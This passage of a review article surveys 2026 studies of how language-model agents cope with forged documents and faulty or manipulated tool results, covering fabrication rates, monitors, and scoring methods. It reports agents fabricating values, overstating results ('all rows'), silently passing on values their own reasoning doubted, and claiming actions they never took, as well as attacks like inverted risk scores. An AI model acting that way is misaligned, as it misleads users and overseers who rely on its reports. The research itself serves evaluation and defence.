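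But overriding a document works only if the model already knows the answer. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested a model with facts retrieved for an unrelated question, under a prompt that allowed it to use its own knowledge. Its answers scored 0.551 out of 1 on questions it could answer without help and 0.006 on the rest. In DeepStress, when systems were given only false documents, GPT-5-mini on its medium setting still answered 60% of one set of questions about Wikipedia topics, but every system scored close to zero on questions that models can't answer from memory. No model learned a particular customer's delivery date in training, so agents often can't follow RAGStress's rule when the question is about private records. The best they can do then is find a second source or admit doubt.

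The disagreement comes partly from the instructions. FaithEval's prompt restricts the model to the text, and RAGStress's prompt doesn't. A model could in principle do well on both by following a false text only when told to. Developers can also choose between the two rules according to what the user wants to know. FaithEval's rule fits a tool that summarises contracts, extracts figures from a company's accounts or answers questions about its internal policies, because the user wants to know what the document contains. RAGStress's rule fits a tutor, a public health service or a web search assistant, where the facts are mostly public and stable and nobody has vetted the documents.

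Neither of these multiple-choice tests gives credit for answering and also pointing out the conflict, which was the most useful reply in the refund example. FaithEval has a separate task in which two documents disagree and the right reply is "conflict", but telling models to look for conflicts lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

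Building regulations change, so a model can't safely rely on its memory of them, but it can't safely trust every document either, because a forged amendment can look just like a real one. In one test, He planted three forged notices, one of which lowered the required height of guarding at the edge of a roof from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. All 18 answers repeated the forgery. The scoring program often marked them correct anyway, because they also mentioned the genuine value, though as one no longer in force. Of the defences He tested against other planted passages, the most effective removed any passage from a document missing from a list of official files, whatever the passage claimed. That list can't distinguish a forged amendment from a real one that nobody has added yet, so someone still has to check each new document before adding it.

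## What faulty tool results do to agents

A corrupted document gives a model something false to repeat. Tools can also refuse a request, time out or return only half the data, and the agent then has to decide whether to try again, look elsewhere or give up. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford compared nine such faults. Agents mostly admitted they had no answer when a tool refused access, but they gave a confident wrong answer in more than a third of runs when it returned incomplete data without an error message.

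### Nine faults in 30 tasks

The RetryRealistic test environment gives an agent eight tools, including a file reader, a database, a calculator and a local web server. Each task takes two to seven tool calls and has a known answer, which the agent can reach another way if a tool fails. Three of the nine faults are temporary (a timeout, a network error and a locked database), and each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six last for the whole run. For example, the operating system may refuse to open a file, or a query may return only some of its rows however often the agent repeats it.

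The researchers ran each of four agents three times on every suitable combination of task and fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A judge compared each final answer with the known answer. It graded the agent's answer correct, fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, or an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table gives the results as percentages of each agent's faulted runs.

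| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 18.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 33.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 67.6 | 26.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 62.9 | 18.1 |
| All four | 17.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 |

Claude Haiku gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The last column slightly favors weak agents, because a run that ended without any answer also counts as an honest failure. The researchers also did 360 clean runs but reported results only for the faulted ones, so Llama 8B may have failed many of these tasks even with working tools.

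The type of fault made a large difference. The next table pools the four agents.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 39.5 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 55.6 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 6.6 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 60.0 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 58.3 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 |
| Script ends with an error | 11.1 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
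| Not found | 11.1 | 58.6 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 55.3 | 38.6 |

The 38.3% for partial data is probably too low. In 17 of the 324 runs the agent never made the targeted call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If every fabrication came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

"Fabricated" is a slightly misleading word for what happened in some of these runs. One agent received half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750. The delivered context supports the number but not the words "all rows". Kaynar and colleagues didn't compute a delivered-context score, but a judge that looked mainly at the figure would have passed this answer.

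Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. For fabrication, the difference in their data is small. Fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance and the model for 3.8%, while other things, such as the task and chance, account for most of it.

The researchers' grades of final answers are more reliable than the behaviour labels they tried first. They originally had the judge models sort runs into categories such as retry loops, drifting off the task and fabrication. On a sample of 216 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same category only 67% of the time (kappa 0.58). When they instead graded the final answers against the known ones, they agreed on 94% of runs (kappa 0.91). Sonnet also agreed on 94% of runs with Claude Opus 5.5, whose grades the researchers used for their results. Comparing an answer with a known one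 leaves less to interpret than naming the behaviour behind it. But all three judges come from the same company, and the study reports no human grades, so the researchers could have missed errors that the judges share.

### The same call with different content

The nine faults affected different tools in different tasks, so the second table can't show that the returned content caused the fabrications. Kaynar and colleagues tested this separately by keeping the task, tool and injection point the same and varying only what the tool returned: misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with the message. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, while Llama 8B's barely changed (37% and 33%).

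Honest failures stayed between 22.8% and 24.7% in all three versions, but the message raised the share of correct answers from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5%. An agent has no reason to take the task's alternative route unless it knows a result is missing.

So a refusal doesn't by itself produce honest failures. The 78.1% under denied permission probably came from the agents having no way around the refusal, since the researchers had blocked the command that changes a file's permissions. When the researchers allowed that command, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama 8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

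The researchers use the term silent ingestion for cases where an agent accepts partial data on first contact and builds its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The researchers found that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried it once or not at all. This is weaker evidence for the benefit of retrying than it looks, because truncated data doesn't visibly fail, so those runs land in the low-retry group and their high fabrication rate raises that group's average. When a tool refused access, fabrication was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

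Writing out their reasoning before each action seems to make agents less likely to fabricate. When the researchers removed this step, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. Honest failures fell by about as much as fabrications rose. Agents that have to write about a result are apparently more likely to notice that it looks incomplete.

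Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication only when they could detect the problem. Under denied permission, the fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, it was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows treats its answer as already following the instruction.

### Checking the answer against the tool results

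Kaynar and colleagues then added a second program, the Monitor, to catch what the agents missed. Once an error message appears in a run, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews each further step and can give the agent advice, up to five times. When the agent submits its answer, the Monitor runs a series of checks, most of them in ordinary code:

- **Grounding.** The program picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, it sends the answer back.
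- **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result.
- **Recalculating.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the program works it out from the rows the agent retrieved and sends the answer back if the two differ. This happens before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total often appears in no tool result.
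- **Drift.** A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

An agent whose answer is rejected can revise it and submit it once more, so a mistaken rejection doesn't have to mean losing a correct answer. Mistaken rejections were a serious problem in an early version of the check, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

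With the Monitor, agents answered correctly in 56.3% of faulted runs, up from 45.6%, and fabricated in 10.8%, down from 17.3%. The two Llama agents gained most, one rising from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%. Some of the gain probably came from the supervising model's advice, since that model was stronger than any of the agents. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

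On partial data, the Monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no Monitor. This is partly because the supervisor acts only after an error message, which truncated data doesn't produce. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

A more basic limitation is that the checks on the final answer compare it only with the delivered context, so they miss the same errors as a delivered-context score. In the revenue example, the program would add up the rows the agent had received, get 32,000 and find that the answer matches. To catch the error, it would need information from outside the truncated result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

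### When the correct record is within reach

An agent that receives half a table and no row count may be unable to tell that anything is missing. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tests agents in situations where they can discover the problem. Its benchmark, EnvTrustBench, has 11 scenarios from office and software work, and in each one the agent can access current records that contradict a misleading claim.

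In one scenario, the agent must choose the ledger for a billing job and write its choice to a file. The job request and the official list of sources point to the current ledger, but according to another note, billing still uses an archived one. An agent that writes down the archived ledger has followed what Sheng and colleagues call the false path. In other scenarios, the agent decides whether to replace a password, which backup to restore, or how much of a workspace to delete.

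The study tested 14 combinations of a model and the agent software around it, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each combination ran five cases per scenario, five times each, for a total of 3,850 runs. Agents followed the false path in 3,206 of these runs, or 83.3%. The rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, at 55.3%, and highest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, at 96.4%.

Even the best combination was inconsistent. It avoided the false path in all 25 runs of a scenario about changing a database, but followed it in all 25 runs of a scenario about choosing a login component. In one database run, the agent found a downloaded script that supposedly authorised the change. Running the script would have overwritten the file that recorded the decision. The agent read the script without running it, worked out what it would do, and looked in the current records for an approval. It then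 recorded that only a trial run was allowed.

The 83.3% is hard to interpret as a measure of harm because the experiment has no clean runs. Sheng and colleagues expect agents to choose correctly when nothing misleads them, but didn't test this. They also used the results from each case to guide the design of the next, which may have made the later cases more misleading. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against using its results to estimate how often deployed agents fail. The results do show that agents are often misled even when counterevidence is within reach.

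Cases like these are also hard to score for faithfulness. If the agent has read both the official list and the misleading note, its context supports both ledgers. A judge that looks for any supporting passage will accept either choice, and only a judge that accounts for which source has authority can distinguish the two choices.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) falsified the tools' replies more broadly. Their program, Potemkin, sits between an agent and its search tools, as AgentCheck does. In one set of tests, agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. Their verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when all ten passages were genuine, 40.2% when one was false, and 57.9% when five were false. The first false passage accounted for most of the increase. False passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled agents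 more often (54.8%) than passages in a formal academic style (42.4%) or ones that read like rumours (36.9%).

In other tests, Zhan and colleagues added invented papers to a real network of scientific citations. The references in these papers led only to more invented papers and eventually back to the start. Agents entered such loops in 59.1% of runs and then spent about half of their lookups inside them. These wasted steps wouldn't affect a faithfulness score unless the agent also wrote something false.

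Llama 3 70B entered a loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it followed references in just eight of 450 runs and entered a loop in seven of those. Similarly, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked robust to wrong inputs in Gurram's experiment because it hardly ever ran a tool. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such agents as untested.

### Noticing a conflict and passing it on anyway

These experiments don't show whether agents overlook false results or notice them and use them anyway. The most direct evidence comes from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026, also circulated as "Agents Trust Tools Too Much"). The researchers gave 14 models three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran the agent's code. They then replaced the correct results with plausible false ones. They changed the search answer to one that was out of date or easy to confuse with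 the right one, and replaced one main claim in the summary with a false one. In the code's output, they multiplied every number by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

On average, models adopted the false result in 68.0% of runs with the search tool, 40.1% with the summaries and 35.5% with the code. On questions a model had usually answered correctly without a tool, the false search result led it to a wrong answer 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for code.

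The models usually rejected results that were obviously wrong. When the search returned the answer to an unrelated question, models gave up only 6.6% of the answers they had known. They adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that had the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of wrong results for additions and 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to check without a calculator. Models are least able to spot a tool's errors on problems they can't easily solve alone, which are also the problems where the tool is most useful.

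But models also passed on results that they had questioned. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. The smaller model adopted a wrong number from the code tool in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned some conflict in 87.9% of those runs and the correct value in 73.0%, but it never warned the user. The larger model adopted a wrong number in 173 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of them and the correct value in 64.2%, and it warned the user in 12. Some of these "conflicts" were only remarks about rounding or formatting. The correct values are harder to dismiss, because the models had written them down before giving a different answer.

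Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false search or code result included a warning. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of these warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. A delivered-context score would not reveal the models' doubts, so someone would have to read their reasoning to find them.

Switching on step-by-step reasoning lowered the two Qwen models' adoption of plausible wrong numbers from the code tool by 12.8 and 18.7 percentage points. Kraishan's results complicate the finding that written reasoning protects agents, but don't contradict it. Reasoning models reported faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but changed their plan 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. His measure of reporting counts only problems that an agent writes about, so it would miss any that a reasoning model recognised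 only in its private reasoning.

How the information reaches the model can matter too. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* gave six of the models the same false content as a tool result, in the user's message, and as background text. False search results misled the models at least as often when they came from the user or as background text as when they came from the tool. But models adopted wrong code output in 40.2% of runs when it came from the tool, and in only 1.8% when it came from the user. The agent's access to the tool also differed between these versions, so the source may not be the only cause. Still, a model that handles a false document in its prompt well may not handle a false tool result as well.

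Telling models in the prompt to verify conflicting results with further tool calls helped a little. Adoption of faulty results fell from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with no loss of accuracy on correct results. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption for search further, to 67.6%, but it also made them doubt correct search results, and their accuracy with those fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. In Kraishan's experiment, a line asking agents to check each result did not change how often they reported a problem.

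### Whether larger models cope better

Larger and newer models usually adopt fewer false tool results, with some exceptions, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect from their progress on ordinary tasks.

Wang and Vemuri (*When the Tool Decides*, 2026) found the opposite trend among very small models. They gave Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicts a scientific paper's subject from the network of papers around it. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size) gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time. A model with 7 billion did so 98% of the time, although the tool was often wrong. The larger model usually called the tool only once and didn't request a score, also available from the tool, that was meant to indicate likely errors.

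This is weak evidence that larger models have worse judgement. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the tool, it was usually wrong, and it ended up 12 to 28 points less accurate than the tool. The 7-billion-parameter model, working without any tool, was less accurate than the tool in every group of papers, so following the tool was sensible on average. Wang and Vemuri also instructed the models to consult their tools before answering.

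Iannillo and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, using MCP-Injector and the mix of faults they had derived from public problem reports. They ran 25 tasks with three kinds of agent software, totaling 1,350 runs with and without faults. A judge scored task completion from 0 to 10. Faults lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23, with unfinished runs counted as zero.

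The larger model kept no more of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer faulted runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the time limit on consumer hardware. The paper's title, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is a stronger claim than the data support. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of the score retained runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could still have a substantial advantage. Most of the injected faults were explicit errors. None were truncated results, which caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

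The agent software may also matter. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, held up somewhat better than the other two kinds, but they made fewer tool calls than one of the others and so encountered fewer faults. Some of the high scores came from agents that didn't rely on their tools. One agent converted every unit from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. When Iannillo and colleagues gave no credit for answers like this, the drop in task fulfilment under faults grew from 58% to 63%.

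Larger models look better in comparisons that focus on false content. In RetryRealistic, the larger Llama model fabricated less than the smaller one (18.7% against 25.9%). In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, false summaries overturned 49.0% of the answers that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had known, and 14.1% for the 31-billion-parameter model. False search results overturned 69.8% and 48.6%, and wrong code output overturned 14.9% for both models. The study also tested the two OpenAI models that Iannillo and colleagues used, and the larger one did better with summaries and search but slightly worse with code.

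Newer models have improved too, but not on every measure. Zhan and colleagues repeated their tests with five models from late 2025 and early 2026. When half of the passages were false, the share of wrong verdicts fell from an average of 58.4% to 42.5%. The newer agents still entered the citation loops in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older agents that had used their tools properly. But they left the loops sooner, and spent 36% of their lookups inside them, compared with about 54% for those four.

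The strongest models in the overreliance study did better than its main group's average, but still adopted false search results about half the time: 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered only 90 questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

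## What pass/fail tests and quality scores miss

Whether a pass/fail test catches a false tool result depends on what it counts as a pass. Three kinds of test are easy to confuse. A clean test gives the agent intact data and compares its answer with the correct one. A completion test injects a fault and checks only that the agent finishes and returns output in the required format. An answer test injects a fault and compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

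The table applies them to the four answers about a refund. An answer passes the answer test if it gives all four terms correctly.

| Run | Clean test | Completion test | Answer test | Delivered-context score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats the false limit | pass | pass | fail | 4/4 |
| B: guesses the missing facts | pass | pass | fail | 2/4 |
| C: reports the gap | pass | pass | fail | 2/2 |
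| D: gives the true limit from memory | pass | pass | pass | 3/4 |

The clean test can't distinguish the four answers because they all share the same clean run. The completion test passes A because "90 days" is as well formed as "30 days". If the required format has a field for each of the four terms, C is the only answer that fails, and a developer who adjusts the agent until it passes will teach it to guess.

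The answer test catches the false deadline in A and the free postage in B, but it also fails C, whose only fault is being incomplete. RetryRealistic avoids this by grading honest failures separately from wrong answers.

### Thresholds and lucky guesses

A pass/fail threshold hides how much a faithfulness score changes. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent that averages 0.95 on clean runs and 0.80 on faulted ones passes both times, although its share of unsupported claims has risen from one in 20 to one in five. A fall from 0.76 to 0.74 changes the verdict, but could easily be due to chance. Reporting the size of the drop avoids both problems.

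A faithfulness score can also reveal a lucky guess. Suppose customers ask only where their refund will go, and the tool result is cut off before it gives the destination. The agent always answers "to your original card". If 80% of the customers in the test paid by card, it passes the answer test 80% of the time, and so could an agent that reads the record but sometimes makes a mistake. If they all paid by card, it passes every time. In both cases its delivered-context score is zero, because nothing it read supports the answer.

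With a swapped value, by contrast, an agent that repeats the 90-day limit keeps its perfect delivered-context score but fails the answer test.

A score can also miss a fault when its reference is uncorrupted, if that reference doesn't cover what the fault damaged.

### Unsuitable stocks with a good ranking score

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, found an example of this in agents that recommend stocks. They replayed real 23-turn conversations about investments with ten users. At every turn, the agent read the user's message, called tools for market data and news, recommended three to five stocks, and updated its notes on the user's goals and risk tolerance. Each model went through every conversation twice with the same user messages, once with correct tool data and once with manipulated data. A newer version for ICML 2026, *Sell Me This Stock*, includes eight models instead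 of seven.

Each of the ten stocks had a risk score *r* from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The manipulated tool returned 6 − *r*, so Tesla's 5 became a 1 and Procter & Gamble's 1 became a 5. The tool also changed other figures to match. For example, it cut the volatility of risky stocks to 30% of its real value and doubled that of safe ones. It also added a very risky fund disguised as a safe one, and a news tool put three false headlines above the real news.

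One user had debts, wanted a steady income and tolerated little risk. In both sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same reasoning, which suited the user, and looked for stocks with a risk score of 2 or less. With correct data, it recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. With manipulated data, it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all have a true risk score of 4.

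The researchers measured recommendation quality with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a standard score from 0 to 1. It compares a ranked list with a reference ranking, here an expert's, and gives the top places the most weight. They also calculated a safety-adjusted version that penalises stocks too risky for the user. The table gives the averages for the original seven models.

| Model | NDCG, clean | NDCG, manipulated | Safety-adjusted, clean | Safety-adjusted, manipulated |
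|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.508 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.218 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.272 |

Ordinary NDCG rose for four models and fell by at most 0.022 for the other three. It measures only general relevance, so a risky stock can score as well as a safe one. Blending an expert's safety ranking into the reference, according to each user's risk profile, made little difference, and Claude's score on that version fell only from 0.702 to 0.665.

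The safety-adjusted score fell by between 21% and 43% for six models, but by only 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues report larger losses, between 26% and 49% for all seven, presumably because they averaged many separate ratios instead of dividing one average by the other. The gap is clear for most models in both sets of figures.

*Sell Me This Stock* reports that agents recommended something too risky for the user in 65% to 99% of the turns with manipulated data, but most of this was not caused by the manipulation. In the earlier version, the rate was already between 46% and 78% in clean sessions, and for Claude it rose from 78.3% to 92.6%. The clean rates are high partly because a single unsuitable stock in a list counts as a violation and there were only ten stocks to choose from. Some users also described themselves as cautious but then picked risky stocks. A measure that accounts for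 how far the stocks exceeded the user's limit rose for all seven models, so the manipulation did cause harm, but much less than one would assume from the 65% to 99% violation rates.

### The direct and the memory pathway

False data can affect a recommendation directly, when the agent reads a false risk score and recommends the stock in the same turn. It can also act through memory, by changing the agent's notes about the user. Those notes can influence later recommendations even if the tools are working again.

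In one manipulated session, Claude's notes at turn 3 listed the risky stocks Claude had recommended before. Claude took this to mean that the user accepted more risk, and raised the user's recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate. At turn 12, the user chose Tesla and mentioned feeling more aggressive, so Claude raised the tolerance to high. In the clean session, Claude responded to the same message by raising it only from low to moderate.

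To separate the pathways, the researchers gave Claude manipulated tool data but replaced its notes at every turn with those from the clean session. Claude recommended unsuitable stocks in 94.8% of turns, about as often as when both pathways were open. With correct tool data and the notes from the manipulated session, the rate was 83.0%, compared with 78.3% when both were clean. The direct pathway therefore accounts for most of the increase. The newer version attributes 95% of the violations to the current turn's data, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Claude's clean session had 85% as many violations as its manipulated one.

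A control run by Wu and colleagues casts doubt on their further conclusion that false headlines alone change what agents recommend. The difference in recommendations between two sessions was 0.176 for Claude when only the headlines were false. Two clean sessions already differed by 0.174 to 0.230 for the models run through online services, including Claude. The share of turns with an unsuitable stock also barely changed, from 78.3% to 78.7%.

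### Would a faithfulness score have caught it?

Neither version of the study computed a faithfulness score. A delivered-context score might also have stayed high. This inference rests mainly on the finding that when agents cited a risk score the tool had changed, they gave the manipulated value 80% of the time, and the delivered context supports that value. A source score would probably have fallen, because the true risk scores contradict the manipulated ones.

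The inference is weaker for some models. Ministral 3 14B repeated the manipulated value in only 11% of its citations, so its delivered-context score could have dropped. Claude might have lost some points too, because it described 1 as the *highest* risk in 79% of the turns where it cited Tesla's false score of 1. That description fits Tesla's reputation but reverses the scale.

Claude explicitly noted the inversion in its reasoning in about five of 230 turns, but still went along with the data. A second abstract of *Sell Me This Stock* says "not a single turn pushes back", which is true only if noticing the inversion without acting on it doesn't count as pushing back. Asking agents to check their own work failed because they checked it against the same manipulated data. A comparison with the model's own knowledge raised an alarm in 99% to 100% of turns with one leading model, but the recommendations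 were no more suitable overall.

The researchers conclude that a safe system needs to check suitability against data the agent can't influence. How small a discrepancy the check can detect also matters. In the earlier version, a monitor that compared displayed risk scores with the true ones always detected the full manipulation but missed one-point shifts. Those shifts still increased the measure of how far stocks exceeded the user's limit by about 60% as much as the full manipulation did.

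### Violations in successful runs

A pass can also hide problems that have nothing to do with faults. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined agents on τ-bench, a widely used test in which they serve simulated airline and retail customers. The researchers injected no faults. They counted a successful run as sound only if a judge found that the agent had:

- followed the company's policy;
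- described the policy correctly;
- reported the data correctly;
- done what it claimed to have done;
- respected the user's wishes;
- answered the user's questions.

The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, before and after this check.

| Model | Retail, all successes | Retail, sound only | Airline, all successes | Airline, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
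| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one hidden violation. The check also changed the ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary retail success but ranked below it when unsound successes were excluded.

A faithfulness score would find some of these violations, depending on the reference text. A score that compares answers only with tool results is meant to catch misreported data, which made up 5% of GPT-5's violations, 17% of Kimi's and 28% of Mistral's in the airline tasks. If the reference also includes the company's policy, the score covers false statements about the rules as well, and the shares rise to 35%, 65% and 55%. Most of GPT-5's other violations were actions that the policy forbade or promises it did not keep. It repeatedly told a user it would do something and then never made the tool call,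 which checking statements against documents isn't designed to catch.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. This is good evidence that the flagged violations are real, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. The check also counts every violation equally, whether the agent misstates a minor rule or makes up a price.

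*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found procedural violations in 48 of 58 runs (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received a perfect score on a successor to τ-bench, but this doesn't mean that most of those successes were bad for the customer. The paper reports that the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message 449 times in the Claude runs, which broke the instructions but probably harmed nobody. In another example, the agent added $248 and $259 without the required calculator and got the right total.

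These studies are a reason to run the same checks on clean runs as on fault-injected ones, since agents commit many violations even when no fault is injected.

### How far the steps depart from the clean run

Researchers can also compare the steps the agents took. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) compared 614 faulted runs with clean ones on 32 tasks with attached files, such as spreadsheets, reports, images and recordings. The faults damaged the content extracted from these files, for example by swapping table columns or corrupting numbers. The agents worked in teams, and a coordinator chose which agent acted next.

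The researchers reduced each run to a sequence of steps. A step recorded, for example, which agent the coordinator chose, or which tool an agent used and whether the call worked, but not the wording or the values. They then calculated

divergence = edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence.

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a step. If a clean run has three steps and the faulted run has the same three plus six more, the divergence is 6/9, or 0.67. Repeated clean runs of 20 of the tasks had an average divergence of 0.05, so larger values are unlikely to be ordinary variation.

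The steps and the final answer often changed independently, as the shares of faulted runs show.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps nearly the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Steps different | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one run, the researchers put stray symbols into a spreadsheet's number cells. The team of agents took nine steps instead of three, ran its calculations several times, and reached the same answer. In another run, the researchers added a watermark to an image. The agents took exactly the same steps as they had without the watermark but left some entries out of a list of fractions.

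Mazhar and colleagues count a run as a recovery when its path differs from the clean run's but its answer is the same. That answer may be wrong in both runs, and this could be common. Only 16.3% of runs that used more than twice as much text as the clean run gave a correct answer, compared with 23.8% of those that used less than 1.2 times as much. The 40.3% counted as recoveries is therefore not the share of runs in which a team overcame the fault and got the task right.

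Divergence is more useful for finding where a fault took effect than for judging whether it did harm. In the refund example, an agent that repeats the false 90-day limit takes the same steps as in the clean run, so its divergence is zero. An agent that notices the truncated record and looks it up again has a higher divergence and gives a better answer. Monitoring how much text an agent uses has the same weakness. Runs that silently went wrong typically used no more text than clean runs, while runs that took a detour and reached the same answer typically used 1.5 times as much.

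### Repeated runs under faults

Gupta's ReliabilityBench keeps the pass/fail verdict but applies it under more conditions. Its main measure is

*R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) = the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks,

where *ε* is how heavily the experimenter rewords the task and *λ* is how often tools fail. An ordinary benchmark score is *R*(1, 0, 0), with one run, the original wording and no faults. Raising *k* shows how consistent an agent is. If each run succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, two runs both succeed 81% of the time and four all succeed 66% of the time.

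Repeating a task reveals guesses that vary from run to run, but not an agent that always guesses "card". Checking for violations too can lower the success rate much further. In the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues studied, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs and completed 58% of tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

Gupta injected faults such as timeouts, request limits, partial responses and outdated data. Reliability fell by 7.5% for agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting, and by 10.0% for agents that also reflected on their failures. With faults and rewording combined, reliability fell from 96.9% to 84.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Request limits appeared to be the most harmful fault and timeouts the least, but the difference was only 75 successes out of 80 compared with 79 out of 80. The two models are now old. Gupta also ran each task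 only twice at three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, so the results cover only six points of the surface that the formula describes.

ReliabilityBench also gives the same result to an agent that abandons a booking and one that books the wrong flight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for measuring the severity of failures separately from robustness, which would distinguish the two. ReliabilityBench checks only the final state of the system, so what the agent tells the customer doesn't affect the result.

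## When a fault-injection result can be trusted

A run with an injected fault is informative about an agent only if the fault reached the agent and changed something the task depends on. To blame the agent for believing a falsehood, a researcher must also show that it had a fair chance to notice the falsehood. Checking these conditions can change the numbers considerably, and sometimes the conclusions.

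### Faults that never arrive

Fault injection often depends on a particular tool call, which the agent may not make. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, each fault fires on the first matching call, so an agent that never makes that call does the task without the fault.

In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and wrong values, which could affect almost any call, fired in 99% and 97% of trials. The missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults depended on the agent calling one specific tool. They fired in 71% and 74% of trials, even though Kraishan had picked that tool from the task's reference solution. He excluded the trials in which no fault fired, which left 1,694 of 1,920.

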